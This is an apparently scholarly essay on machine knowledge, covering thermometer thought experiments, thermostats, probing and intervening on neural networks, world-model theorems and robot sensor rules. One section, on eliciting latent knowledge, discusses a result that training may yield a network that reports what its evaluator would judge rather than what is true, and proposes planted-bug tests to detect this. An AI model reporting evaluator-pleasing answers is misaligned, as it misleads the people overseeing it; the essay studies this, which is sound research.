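Keith Lehrer invented Mr Truetemp in a 1990 textbook, and Sankey (2022) quotes the story in full in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*. A surgeon implants a tiny, very reliable device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of it. Truetemp has no idea that the device is there, never checks his thoughts against a thermometer, and is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. He has accessible information about the temperature and can act on it, but most philosophers who discuss him doubt that he knows the temperature.

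Lehrer was sure that Truetemp does not know the temperature, because Truetemp has no idea whether his thoughts about it are reliable. Sankey writes that many people share the intuition. The story's target was process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The story works just as well against the correlational account. If the device is right in every possible situation on the list, Truetemp's state carries the temperature, so on this account he knows it. By positive introspection, his state also carries the fact that it carries the temperature, so the account implies that he even knows that he knows, which sounds worse.

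Sankey's diagnosis is that Truetemp lacks intellectual virtue. On one conception a virtue is a skill, like an archer's, and Truetemp has never practised detecting temperatures. On another it is a trait of character, such as curiosity or conscientiousness, and Truetemp never looks into where these thoughts come from. (Sankey doesn't blame him, since the surgery also made him unreflective.)

Neither conception helps much in judging machines. The corridor robot has never practised using its distance sensor and isn't curious about it. Engineers install a robot's sensors much as the surgeon installed Truetemp's device. If that prevents knowledge, no robot knows anything through its sensors. Practice seems a doubtful requirement for people too, because Sankey's list of reliabilist virtues includes inborn capacities such as sight. He also mentions a 2004 paper in which J. R. Beebe defended reliabilism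 by pointing out how much Truetemp's brain must have adapted to the device, which on that view has become something like a new sense.

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, offers a more useful requirement, that a cognitive ability must be reliable and must also fit in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. The nearest equivalent in a robot is a circuit that checks one sensor against another. If the designer's list contains no broken sensors, such a circuit adds nothing, because one reading of 40 degrees already carries the temperature. If sensors can break, a single reading carries only "it is 40 degrees or this sensor is broken", while two matching readings carry the stronger "it is 40 degrees or both sensors are broken".

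So once the designer stops assuming that the device works, the correlational test can detect some of what Truetemp lacks. If the device cannot fail, the defender has to say that Truetemp knows the temperature and just can't justify his belief. As Sankey acknowledges, a committed reliabilist can accept that Truetemp has knowledge. This seems right for a robot, since one that could act on the temperature but not justify its reading would still do everything the designer wanted.

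### The helper and the broken thermometer

Pritchard's own example is harder for the defender. Temp forms his beliefs about the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its reading wanders at random within a certain range. But a helper hidden in the room controls the heating, and whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper brings the room to the temperature it shows, so Temp's beliefs are always true.

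By the correlational test, Temp knows the temperature, because in every possible situation where he sees 21, the room is at 21 degrees. Pritchard thinks Temp clearly doesn't know it. In his view, Temp's beliefs have the wrong *direction of fit*, because the room changes to match them when they ought to match the room.

Pritchard uses Temp against theories on which knowledge is just true belief that isn't true by luck. Such theories often rely on a principle called *safety*, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. This principle needs careful wording to handle beliefs that could not have been false at all. Suppose someone believes that 12 × 13 = 156 because a calculator that gives random answers happens to show 156. She could easily have used the calculator in the same way, seen 157 and believed that, so Pritchard counts her belief as unsafe. A designer can use the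 same idea to explain why the calculator is bad. Its display trivially carries the correct product, as everything does, because the product could not have been different, but it often shows numbers whose assigned meanings are false.

Temp's beliefs are safe even on this wording, because any belief he formed by looking at the thermometer would be true. Pritchard argues that no principle of this type could exclude him. Such principles require beliefs to match the facts across a range of possible situations, and a match does not show which depends on the other. Mutual information does not show this either, since its formula gives the same number if we exchange X and Y.

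He therefore adds a condition that the belief must be true as a product of the person's cognitive ability. Temp fails it because the helper makes his belief true. Alvin, whose brain lesion makes him believe that he has a brain lesion, fails it too. His belief does depend on the fact, and in the right direction, but his abilities have nothing to do with its being true. This verdict carries over less well to machines. Engineers often fit a lamp that lights up when a fuse blows, and people accept its report even though the fault itself produces it.

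In *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues that Pritchard's ability condition still fails to guarantee the right direction of fit. The case of Temp shows why it might fail. Temp reads the thermometer correctly with his own eyes, so his abilities contribute something to his being right, and Pritchard has to explain why that contribution is not enough.

Suppose Temp finds out about the helper and goes on using the thermometer. The room still changes to match the reading, but Temp can now infer the temperature from the reading, and it would be hard to deny that he knows it. So the wrong direction of dependence cannot, by itself, be what kept him from knowing. The ability condition accounts for the change better, because he is now right as a result of his own understanding of the arrangement.

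A simple machine has no beliefs about how its thermometer works, so it cannot be in the position of either the ignorant or the informed Temp, but its designer can. A designer who knew about the helper could properly use the reading, while one who didn't would be relying on a false assumption, although both would build the same circuit.

### The thermostat's set-point

An ordinary thermostat does the helper's job. It has a sensor reading and a set-point, the temperature the owner has chosen. Macmillan's *A Thermostat Regulates Temperature* explains that the thermostat switches the furnace or the air conditioner on or off in response to the difference between the two. Suppose the heating and cooling can cope with any weather, and we consider only situations in which the room has had time to settle. Then whenever the set-point is 20 degrees, the room is at about 20 degrees. By the correlational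 test, the set-point carries the room's approximate temperature, just as the sensor reading does. Most people, however, would call the reading the thermostat's information about the room and the set-point its goal.

An engineer can tell them apart by changing one thing and seeing what follows.

| State | If someone heats or cools the room, does the state change to match? | If someone changes the state, does the room change to match? |
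|---|---|---|
| Working thermometer's reading | yes | no |
| Truetemp's thought | yes | no |
| Reading of Temp's broken thermometer | no | yes, because of the helper |
| Thermostat's sensor reading | yes | no (a false low reading makes the room hotter) |
| Thermostat's set-point | no | yes |

The difference matters when something happens that the designer left off the list. If the furnace breaks in January, the sensor reading falls with the temperature, but the set-point stays at 20. A designer who used the set-point as a record of the room's temperature would get no warning from it that the pipes were about to freeze.

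The defender has a good reply to the set-point example. The set-point carries information about the temperature only because the list assumes that the heating works and has had time to act. Kaelbling and Rosenschein suggested that designers could develop perception separately from action, and a designer who does so will leave that assumption out. The room can then be at any temperature while the set-point is 20, so the set-point carries no information about the temperature. The sensor reading still does, because its link to the temperature depends only on the sensor.

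But this also discards information that agents really have about their own effects on the world. For example, the darkroom controller has a bit that holds its last command to the lamp. The lamp depends on this bit, not the reverse, so the bit is like the set-point. Yet the controller needs it, together with a bright reading, to tell that the door is open. If we ignore everything that holds only because of the controller's actions, the bit no longer carries any information about the lamp, and the controller loses its information about the door. Similarly, a person who has just switched off the lamp in the next room usually knows that it is off without going to look.

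Theorists also disagree about how much a machine has to track to control something. In 1970 Conant and Ashby presented a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning roughly that their structures match. They concluded that good regulation requires a model. A household thermostat seems to regulate temperature without much of a model. It has no internal value for whether a window is open or how many people are in the room, but it compensates for both because each affects the temperature, which the thermostat responds to.

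The theorem may not apply to the thermostat, which lets the room cool a little before acting and so falls short of the best possible control. Also, an isomorphism is a form of structural correspondence, which is not enough for representation by itself, as the twenty screws in a drawer showed.

### Is the repaired account still correlational?

A theorist could keep the correlational account but also require that the agent be able to act on the information. This excludes the rock, the wallpaper and most of the vacuum cleaner's video. Requiring the agent to actually use the information would be too strict, given the case of the ship. The theorist could also require that the state depend on the fact, with some exception for facts that the agent brings about or foresees.

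An account with only these additions is still correlational, because neither depends on what a state is supposed to mean. We can test dependence by changing the fact and watching the state, and accessibility by asking whether the agent's action could vary with the state before some deadline. The robot in the sunlit corridor meets every requirement for knowing that there is either an obstacle or sunlight, but none of them connects its 1 with obstacles in particular.

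The direction of dependence does not distinguish the set-point from the lamp bit. The world depends on the state in both cases, but the lamp bit can serve as a record of the lamp, while the set-point is normally only a target. The difference lies in how the rest of the machine uses them. When the set-point and the sensor reading differ, the thermostat changes the room and leaves the set-point alone. The darkroom controller combines the lamp bit with the light sensor's reading to get information about the door. If an engineer connected the set-point to a second circuit that used it to determine whether the room was warm enough for houseplants, the set-point would become a record as well as a target, although its relation to the room would not have changed.

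So the theorist has to consider what a state is for, as Dretske and Millikan did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes such views as tying meaning to the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. This condition gives the state an assigned meaning and makes the account representational in the broad sense, though it does not require sentences. An agent would know p if it had a state that carried p and whose assigned meaning was p, and if it could use the state accordingly.

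This combined account is less exposed to puzzles about where meanings come from, such as the robot circuit copied by accident in a scrapyard. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* asks whether an accurate textbook would mean anything if it had formed by chance in a cloud of space dust, and treats the answer as more or less a matter of choice. For knowledge of contingent facts, the choice makes little difference. The dust could have formed the sentence "Everest is 8,849 metres high" whatever Everest's height, so the sentence does not carry that fact and fails the combined account even if it has a meaning.

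Rosenschein's method produces machines that satisfy most of this account, because each value has an assigned meaning and a guarantee that the meaning is true. People who think only the guarantee matters for knowledge and people who think the meaning matters too can build the same circuit and agree about when it will fail. They have more to disagree about when nobody assigned the meanings, as with an animal's brain or a machine that learned its internal states in training. They have to work out what such a state is for before they can ask whether it is ever wrong.

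## Looking for knowledge inside trained networks

Suppose an engineer gives the corridor robot a camera and replaces its circuit with a neural network. The network has 64 activations between the camera and the motor, and training adjusts its weights until the robot stops hitting things. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of the activations, and nobody can list all the pictures the camera might take. To find out whether the network carries or represents the fact that the path is blocked, a researcher has to record the activations or interfere with them.

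### Reading a fact out of the activations

Experimenters usually look for knowledge in a network with a *probe*, a second model trained to predict a fact from the network's internal state. For the robot, an experimenter might record the activations at 10,000 moments and note each time whether the path was blocked. She trains the probe on 8,000 of these records, without changing the robot's network, and tests it on the other 2,000. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "blocked" if the total is high enough.

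Suppose the probe is right 98% of the time. The activations then correlate with obstacles in her sample, which is weaker than carrying the fact. Even a perfect score would not guarantee that the correlation holds in situations she did not record. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies obstacles. If the cleaners usually leave their boxes by the lifts, a probe that detects lift doors will score well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe that seems to detect grammar may be detecting how common a word is.

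A powerful probe can also compute things that the network never computed. A probe that could divide, for example, would report the factors of the number 8051 stored in a register even if the machine itself could not divide. If the robot's activations preserve most of the camera's picture, a large enough probe can find the box by itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline.

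A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Suppose the path is blocked exactly when one of two activations is high and the other is low. Together, the activations determine whether the path is blocked, but no linear probe can detect this, because no weighted sum of them separates blocked paths from clear ones. *Excess Separability* therefore treats a negative result as weak evidence that the information is absent.

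*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic network the complete input constrains the activations, so they cannot contain information about the world that the input lacked. Training can change how the network arranges that information and whether its later layers use it.

### Control tasks and interventions

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed testing a probe on a meaningless task as well as the real one. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes their method, which they designed for language networks. They gave each word a random label, used the same label wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. This *control task* has nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well on it only by memorising. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the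 control task.

The difference in a probe's accuracy on the real task and the control task can be small even when the tasks are very different. Voita and Titov found in 2020 that at one layer a probe scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, a selectivity of 5.6 points. They also measured how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn how to predict the labels from them. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the control task's random labels took 470, so the random labels were much harder to learn, even though the probe predicted them almost as accurately.

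An experimenter could give each corridor in the robot's building a random label in the same way. If the probe learned obstacles easily but learned these labels only with great effort, that would be evidence against memorising. The probe could still be detecting lift doors rather than obstacles, and the result would not show that the motor depends on the information.

A researcher has to change a network's activations to find out whether the network uses a property that a probe can detect. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect a property, deleted the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated these steps to remove the property. They then measured how the network's behaviour changed. Because deleting any direction may do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They concluded that a probe's accuracy did not correlate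 with how much the property mattered to the network's task.

The experimenter can also push the activations along a direction instead of deleting it. She moves them from the side the probe classifies as "clear" to the side it classifies as "blocked" and checks whether the robot brakes in an empty corridor. This is like forcing the old register to 1, except that she first has to find something that works like a register.

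A probe may indicate knowledge in a part of a network that has none. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared probes with interventions in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Probes of the full state scored 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon-7B and at least 0.999 at every layer of BAGEL. In Chameleon-7B, an intervention along a single direction in an early layer succeeded. In BAGEL, intervening along one direction or several at once did not produce a "spatially selective effect". With sixteen directions, the control intervention dominated the result.

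Chameleon-7B and BAGEL had almost identical probe scores, but interventions based on what the probes found could steer only Chameleon-7B. Even there, the perfect scores did not indicate which layer to intervene in. Since intervening in every layer takes much more computation than probing every layer, it makes sense to use probes to choose candidates and interventions to test them. The failed interventions in BAGEL do not prove that the model makes no use of the information, because its later layers might use it in a way that these interventions did not affect.

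### Questioning an agent that had learned to explore

Language networks do not move around in the world they describe. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, probed agents that explored a simulated L-shaped room. The room held objects of up to 50 kinds and 10 colours, and an agent saw it only through a small first-person picture. The agent earned a point the first time it visited each object, and could earn the points again once it had visited them all.

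At the end of each 900-step episode, a second network, the decoder, received the agent's internal state and a question in English, such as "What shape is the red object?", and gave a one-word answer. Training the decoder did not alter the agent, so the agent was never trained to remember anything in order to answer questions.

One agent learned only to explore. Two others also learned to predict what they would see next. Of these, the contrastive agent had to tell the true future view from views taken from other episodes, while the agent called SimCore had to generate the future picture itself. For comparison, the experimenters trained one agent with blank pictures, so that it had only the questions to go on, and another whose training did include answering questions. The percentages of correct answers were:

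| Question | Questions only | Explorer | Contrastive agent | SimCore | Trained to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types together | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |
| Shape of the object of a given colour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of the object of a given shape | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Number of objects of a given colour | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Colour of the object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |

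All the agents that could see explored well and visited every object more than once. The plain explorer thus reached the objects without keeping their shapes in any form the decoder could read. Making the decoder deeper, up to 12 layers, improved its answers from SimCore's state but never recovered the shapes from the explorer's. The experimenters also left some combinations of color and object out of the decoder's training. For example, the training might include blue cars and green tables but no blue tables. The decoder still answered questions about the missing combinations far better than chance.

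This is good evidence that SimCore's memory held information about objects, because many of them were out of sight by the end of an episode. The questions-only agent shows how well a decoder could do by guessing, and the new combinations make simple memorising less likely. But nobody altered the internal state to see whether the agent would walk somewhere else. The network that generated SimCore's future pictures depended on that state, so the information probably had some use in training, even if it never affected the agent's steering.

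More recent work would require that missing step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* does not count probing alone as an explanation of how a network works. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) runs the probe in reverse, predicting the activations from several known properties at once. This helps separate properties that usually occur together, such as boxes and lift doors. The paper acknowledges that this method, like probing, observes the network without intervening on it.

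### What memory adds to the sensors

Das and colleagues got at memory by waiting until the end of the episode. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, use a measure that separates memory from the senses at any moment. Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the agent's sensors and M the rest of its internal state. The measure is

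R = I(E : M | S) = I(E : M) − I(E : M : S)

The first expression is the average number of bits that the memory M gives about the environment E to someone who already knows S. The second is the mutual information between E and M minus the information that E, M and S all share. Schossau and colleagues describe R as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed".

The original corridor robot has an R of 0, even in the basement where its register is never wrong, because the register only copies the sensor reading. Suppose a robot records whether a door is open, then drives round a corner and senses only a blank wall. If the door was equally likely to be open or shut and nobody has touched it since, R is 1 bit. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone has changed it, R falls to about 0.53 bits.

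The shared term can be negative. Suppose a staircase lamp is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions, and a robot senses one switch and remembers the other. If every combination of positions is equally likely, the memory provides information about the lamp only when combined with the sensor reading, so I(E : M) is 0, R is 1 bit and the shared term is −1 bit.

Schossau and colleagues evolved small digital brains by copying the more successful ones with random mutations. In one task, an agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, which requires remembering where a block was to work out where it will land. Only about 10% of populations reach the best solution, and the rest usually get stuck at about 80% of the maximum score. Citing earlier experiments, they report that R rises during evolution when a task requires knowledge of the environment, and that purely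 reactive agents do not reach the best performance. In their own experiments, they multiplied each agent's score by one of eight measures of its brain, including R, so that a mutation that improved memory could survive even if it did not yet improve catching. Well-chosen measures helped populations reach the best solutions.

Schossau and colleagues call R a measure of representation, but it meets few of the conditions that philosophers set for representation. R doesn't specify what any state stands for, so no state can be wrong. It also doesn't require the agent to use the information it has. Schossau and colleagues give the example of an agent that has information about an approaching threat but doesn't respond. A vacuum cleaner that stored a year of video would have a very large R. R improves on plain mutual information by excluding whatever the sensors already supply, but it is still a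 correlational measure.

### A world model in the agent's choices

Some theorists try to show in advance that a capable agent must contain a model of its world. *World model* is a loose term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it for any approximation of the environment's *transition probabilities*, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

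An observer can extract these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot faces a door with a worn latch. Each push opens the door with probability 0.7, and the door then swings shut. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives: beep first, then have the door open at most 6 times in 10 pushes, or flash a light first, then have it open more than 6 times. A robot that is good at such goals should flash, because the chance of more than 6 openings is 0.65. If we change the 6 to 7, it should beep, because the chance of at most 7 openings is 0.62. An observer who has never seen the door can infer from where the robot switches that a push opens the door about 70% of the time.

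The theorem puts a limit on the error. Let n be the largest number of subgoals in a row that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, meaning that on every goal of that length or shorter it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability, then

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is good only at goals concerning the next state.

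The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the complete state and does not choose at random. A latch that keeps wearing out violates the assumption of constant probabilities. The competence condition is also demanding, because it covers every goal up to the given length. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

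*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions by allowing agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and agents that see only part of the state. It covers an environment in which every state looks the same, where an agent can do as well as possible by choosing the likelier alternative and then moving at random. Cifuentes remarks that this agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concern what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world at all. The "model" in these theorems is therefore information about how the world behaves in general, and an agent could have it without knowing whether the door in front of it is open now.

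This is a correlational result, with competence as one of the assumed constraints. A competent robot would never make these choices if the door opened only 20% of the time, so the pattern of choices carries information about the approximate probability. Richens and colleagues point out that their method recovers the true probabilities, which is more than just interpreting the agent as having beliefs and desires, since we could do that even for an agent that acts purely at random.

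This does not prove that the agent has a representation, because a robot could pass by looking up each answer in a table. The proof needs only n goals, and a table could hold the answers to those. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so no table could cover them all, and a truly general agent presumably has something more compact. Richens and colleagues say that they show a model encoded in the agent's choices, without showing that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

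They also doubt that interventions settle the question. In their view, an experimenter who changes a network's activations and expects it to act sensibly, as if the world had changed, comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. This objection seems too strong where the result could have gone either way, as it did in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace Conant and Ashby's claim about regulators with one that covers every successful regulator, however simple or clumsy. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a *regulating set*, which the system never leaves once inside.

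In this example, a thermostat's only internal state is whether the heater is on. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees, turns it off at 21, and does not change it at 20. It succeeds if the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees.

| Heater now | Room now | Room a minute later | Heater a minute later |
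|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |

Each row leads to another row, so these four combinations form a regulating set. The observer interprets each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it. With the heater on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and with the heater off, that it is at 20 or 21.

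Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change as a reasoner's would. With the heater on, a reasoner who starts from "19 or 20" expects 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then shows that the room has not reached 21, the reasoner can conclude that it is at 20. But the heater stays on, so the attributed belief is again "19 or 20". This belief is true but less precise than the evidence allows, and the theorem permits this kind of forgetting. Rosenschein's update rule works similarly, except that his designer starts from the meanings and derives the machine from them.

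If the regulating set is the list of possible situations, the attributed belief is the strongest proposition that the agent's state carries. The theorem therefore guarantees correlational information in every regulator, though for some it guarantees very little. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the doorstop's model trivial, unlike a detective's, which changes with each clue.

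The attributed beliefs can be false if the observer keeps the same interpretation when conditions change. If a window breaks and the room falls to 15 degrees with the heater on, the thermostat still "believes" that it is at 19 or 20. The possibility of error is one mark of representation, but here the error depends on the observer's choices of what counts as success and which regulating set to use. Another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same state. Virgo and colleagues say that models are imposed on a system "from outside", although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. So their theorem, unlike the one about transition probabilities, shows only that an interpretation is available. For a thermostat, the designer's specification can settle what counts as success. For a trained network, the obvious substitute is whatever its training rewarded, but that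 may fit more than one goal.

### Asking the network

Asking a network questions may not replace probing it, because it is difficult to train a network to report what it believes, including about matters the trainers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues named this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formulate it mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

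They define when an agent is *in a position to correctly guess* a variable, such as whether a footballer is offside. For every set of observations the agent could have, one value of the variable must be the most likely, and that value must be the true one with probability 1. They prove that this holds exactly when the observations make one value certain. A referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time is therefore not in a position to guess correctly, even though his best guess is nearly always right. The robot in the sunlit corridor is not in a position to guess correctly either.

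This definition is almost the correlational test, except that it concerns what the agent observes, while K(x, p) can concern any part of its internal state. A referee whose linesmen are always right is in a position to guess correctly, even if he thinks they have taken bribes and overrules them. Friedl and colleagues prove that, for agents in such a position, the best guess is always true above some level of capability, so honest answers and true answers are the same.

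Rewarding true answers may not be enough to make a network report what is true. Suppose an engineer trains a network to say whether programs are correct, and she labels every training program correctly. Two policies would score perfectly in training: saying whether the program is correct, and saying whether the engineer would judge it correct. They give different answers when a program has a bug too subtle for her to see. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training method does not favor any one of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the one that imitates the evaluator, even though the evaluator never made a mistake in training. If she did make mistakes that the network could learn to predict, every fully capable agent would imitate her.

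The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also does not apply to a method that has some reason to favour the honest agent. The result about honest and true answers further assumes that the agent makes a single decision, that the best answer depends on the state of the world, and that the answer affects only the agent's score. The whole framework assumes that the agent has beliefs and that its model of the world has the same variables as the questioner's, so it does not address how to find out what a trained network's states mean.

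Friedl and colleagues suggest that methods for reading a network's internals might supply better feedback. However, a probe trained on the engineer's labels would have the same ambiguity, because it could find the activations that go with "correct" or those that go with "the engineer would call it correct". To tell which it has found, an experimenter needs programs on which the two differ, such as programs with planted bugs that the engineer will miss.

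## Perception that never errs and the truths it misses

An engineer who builds a machine's perception and knows its sensor's maximum error can work out, before the machine runs, which readings guarantee a fact. She does not need a probe to find out what the machine knows. She can then choose a *reporting rule*, which specifies the readings on which perception will report the fact. The rule is *sound* if perception never reports p when p is false, and *complete* if it always reports p when p is true.

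A rule that never reports p is trivially sound, and one that reports p on every reading is trivially complete. A rule can be sound and complete only if no reading can occur both when p is true and when p is false. If some reading can, the rule must treat the two cases alike, because its report depends only on the reading. Reporting p on that reading makes the rule unsound, and not reporting it makes the rule incomplete. Choosing at random would produce each error some of the time.

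### Three rules for a robot on a track

*The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) describes a robot on a straight track with positions numbered 0 to 10. The robot starts at 0 and moves right one position at a time. Its sensor gives a whole number from 0 to 10 that differs from the true position by at most 1, so at position 5 it may give 4, 5 or 6. The robot has to halt at position 2 or beyond, so perception should report the fact "the position is at least 2".

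| Reading | Possible positions | Is the position at least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | only at 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | only at 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | yes |

Readings of 1 and 2 can each occur whether the fact is true or false, so no rule based on a single reading is both sound and complete.

Huang and van der Meyden specify which readings are possible, but not how often each occurs. Suppose the possible readings at each position are equally likely. We can then compare three rules for reporting the fact, with minimum readings of 2, 3 and 4.

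| True position | Report from 2 | Report from 3 | Report from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always right | always right | always right |
| 1 | false report 1/3 of the time | always right | always right |
| 2 | misses 1/3 of the time | misses 2/3 of the time | always misses |
| 3 | always right | misses 1/3 of the time | misses 2/3 of the time |
| 4 | always right | always right | misses 1/3 of the time |
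| 5 to 10 | always right | always right | always right |

Reporting from 2 is neither sound nor complete, but it is wrong less often than the other two rules if the robot spends equal time at every position. To be complete, the rule would have to report from 1, and perception would then be wrong two thirds of the time at position 1.

Reporting the fact at readings of 3 or more is sound, and no sound rule that uses a single reading can report it more often, because every reading of 3 or more guarantees the fact and no lower reading does. Reporting it only at 4 or more is also sound but needlessly cautious, because it ignores readings of 3. A robot that halted only on readings of 4 or more would still stop in the right part of the track. But as Huang and van der Meyden point out, it would sometimes keep moving when it already knew that it was safe to halt.

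With the same sensor, the only sound rule for some facts is one that never reports them. One such fact, from an example with a similar robot in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, is that the position is 2, 4 or 6. Every reading leaves at least two neighbouring positions open, and at least one of them is odd. *Reasoning About Knowledge* therefore concludes that the robot never knows this fact, even when it is at position 4.

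### Where the missed truths go

Suppose the robot is at position 2, but perception does not report that its position is at least 2. This has three possible causes, each with a different remedy.

The sensor may have given 2, which it could also have given at position 1. No rule can extract the fact from that reading, so the robot needs a better sensor or another reading. Or the sensor may have given 3, but the designer chose to report only from 4. She can then recover the missed truth by changing the rule, with no downside. Or the sensor may have given 3 a moment ago and 2 now. If the register copies only the latest verdict, the report disappears although the robot has not moved. The robot had the information, but its state could not store it, much as the car park's register could not store the number of cars.

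An agent that remembers its readings can narrow down its position more than a single reading allows. Suppose a stationary robot reads 2 and then 4. The first reading is compatible with positions 1, 2 and 3, and the second with positions 3, 4 and 5, so the robot must be at position 3. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* describes the same effect in a formal logic of action. When a sensor's error has a strict bound, each reading rules out the positions incompatible with it, so an agent that already knows its exact position still knows it after another inexact reading.

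If the robot moves between readings, its memory has to account for the movement. After a reading of 4 and one attempt to move, which may fail, the robot is somewhere from 3 to 6. If it then reads 2, it must be at 3. Based on the latest reading alone, it could still have been at position 1.

One bit of memory is enough for the fact "the position is at least 2". The designer can make the register switch on at the first reading of 3 or more and stay on. The robot never moves left, so the report stays true, like a lower bound on Fred's age. If the sensor's errors are independent, the chance that a robot waiting at position 2 has not yet read 3 after n readings is (2/3)ⁿ. That is about 13% after five readings and under 2% after ten. But if the sensor always gives the same wrong reading at a given place, perhaps because of a reflection from a nearby pillar, waiting there does not help.

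A clock can help in the same way. The robot in *Reasoning About Knowledge* starts at 0 and moves at most one position per time step, so at time 3 it is at position 3 or earlier. If its sensor reads 4 then, it is at position 3 or later. The time and the reading together establish that it is at 3, even if it has forgotten every earlier reading.

### Acting exactly when the robot knows

A designer can also start from what the robot should do and leave the readings until later, by writing "move right until you know that your position is at least 2, then halt". Halpern (2000), in *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications*, describes programs with explicit tests for knowledge like this one as *knowledge-based programs*. Because the program does not mention readings, it suits any sensor. The robot halts on a reading of 2 if its sensor is perfect, but has to wait for a reading of 3 if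 the sensor can be wrong by 1.

The designer can prove some things about the program before she chooses the sensor. Whatever the robot knows is true, so if it halts only when it knows that its position is at least 2, it will never halt at 0 or 1. She cannot yet prove that it will halt at all, since a robot with no working sensor might never know where it is.

No circuit can run the program as written, because a machine cannot apply the correlational test to itself. The designer must replace the test for knowledge with one that checks the reading and succeeds in exactly the same cases. The result is an *implementation* of the knowledge-based program.

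A more recent program of this kind, in *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), moves a robot towards a wall until the robot knows that it is close. The robot's sonar gives the correct distance with probability 0.8, a distance one unit too high with probability 0.1, and a distance one unit too low with probability 0.1. In one run, the robot measures two units but moves again because the true distance could be three. It then measures one unit and knows that the wall is at most two units away. How likely each error is makes no difference, because the robot knows something only if it is true in every case the robot considers possible.

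Huang and van der Meyden add a second robot to their track. The original robot, A, starts at 0 and moves right, while the new one, B, starts at 10 and moves left, with the same kind of sensor. They are supposed to approach each other without colliding, but neither can detect the other. B's program moves it left only while B knows that A will never reach the position B would enter.

Whether B can know from its reading that it is safe to move depends on how A acts. If A halts on any reading of 3 or more, it never gets past position 4, because every possible reading there is at least 3. B can therefore safely enter position 5, so it may move if it knows that it is at 6 or beyond, which requires a reading of at least 7. If A's designer had used the rule that reports from 4, A could have reached position 5, and B could no longer have known from a reading of 7 that it was safe to move.

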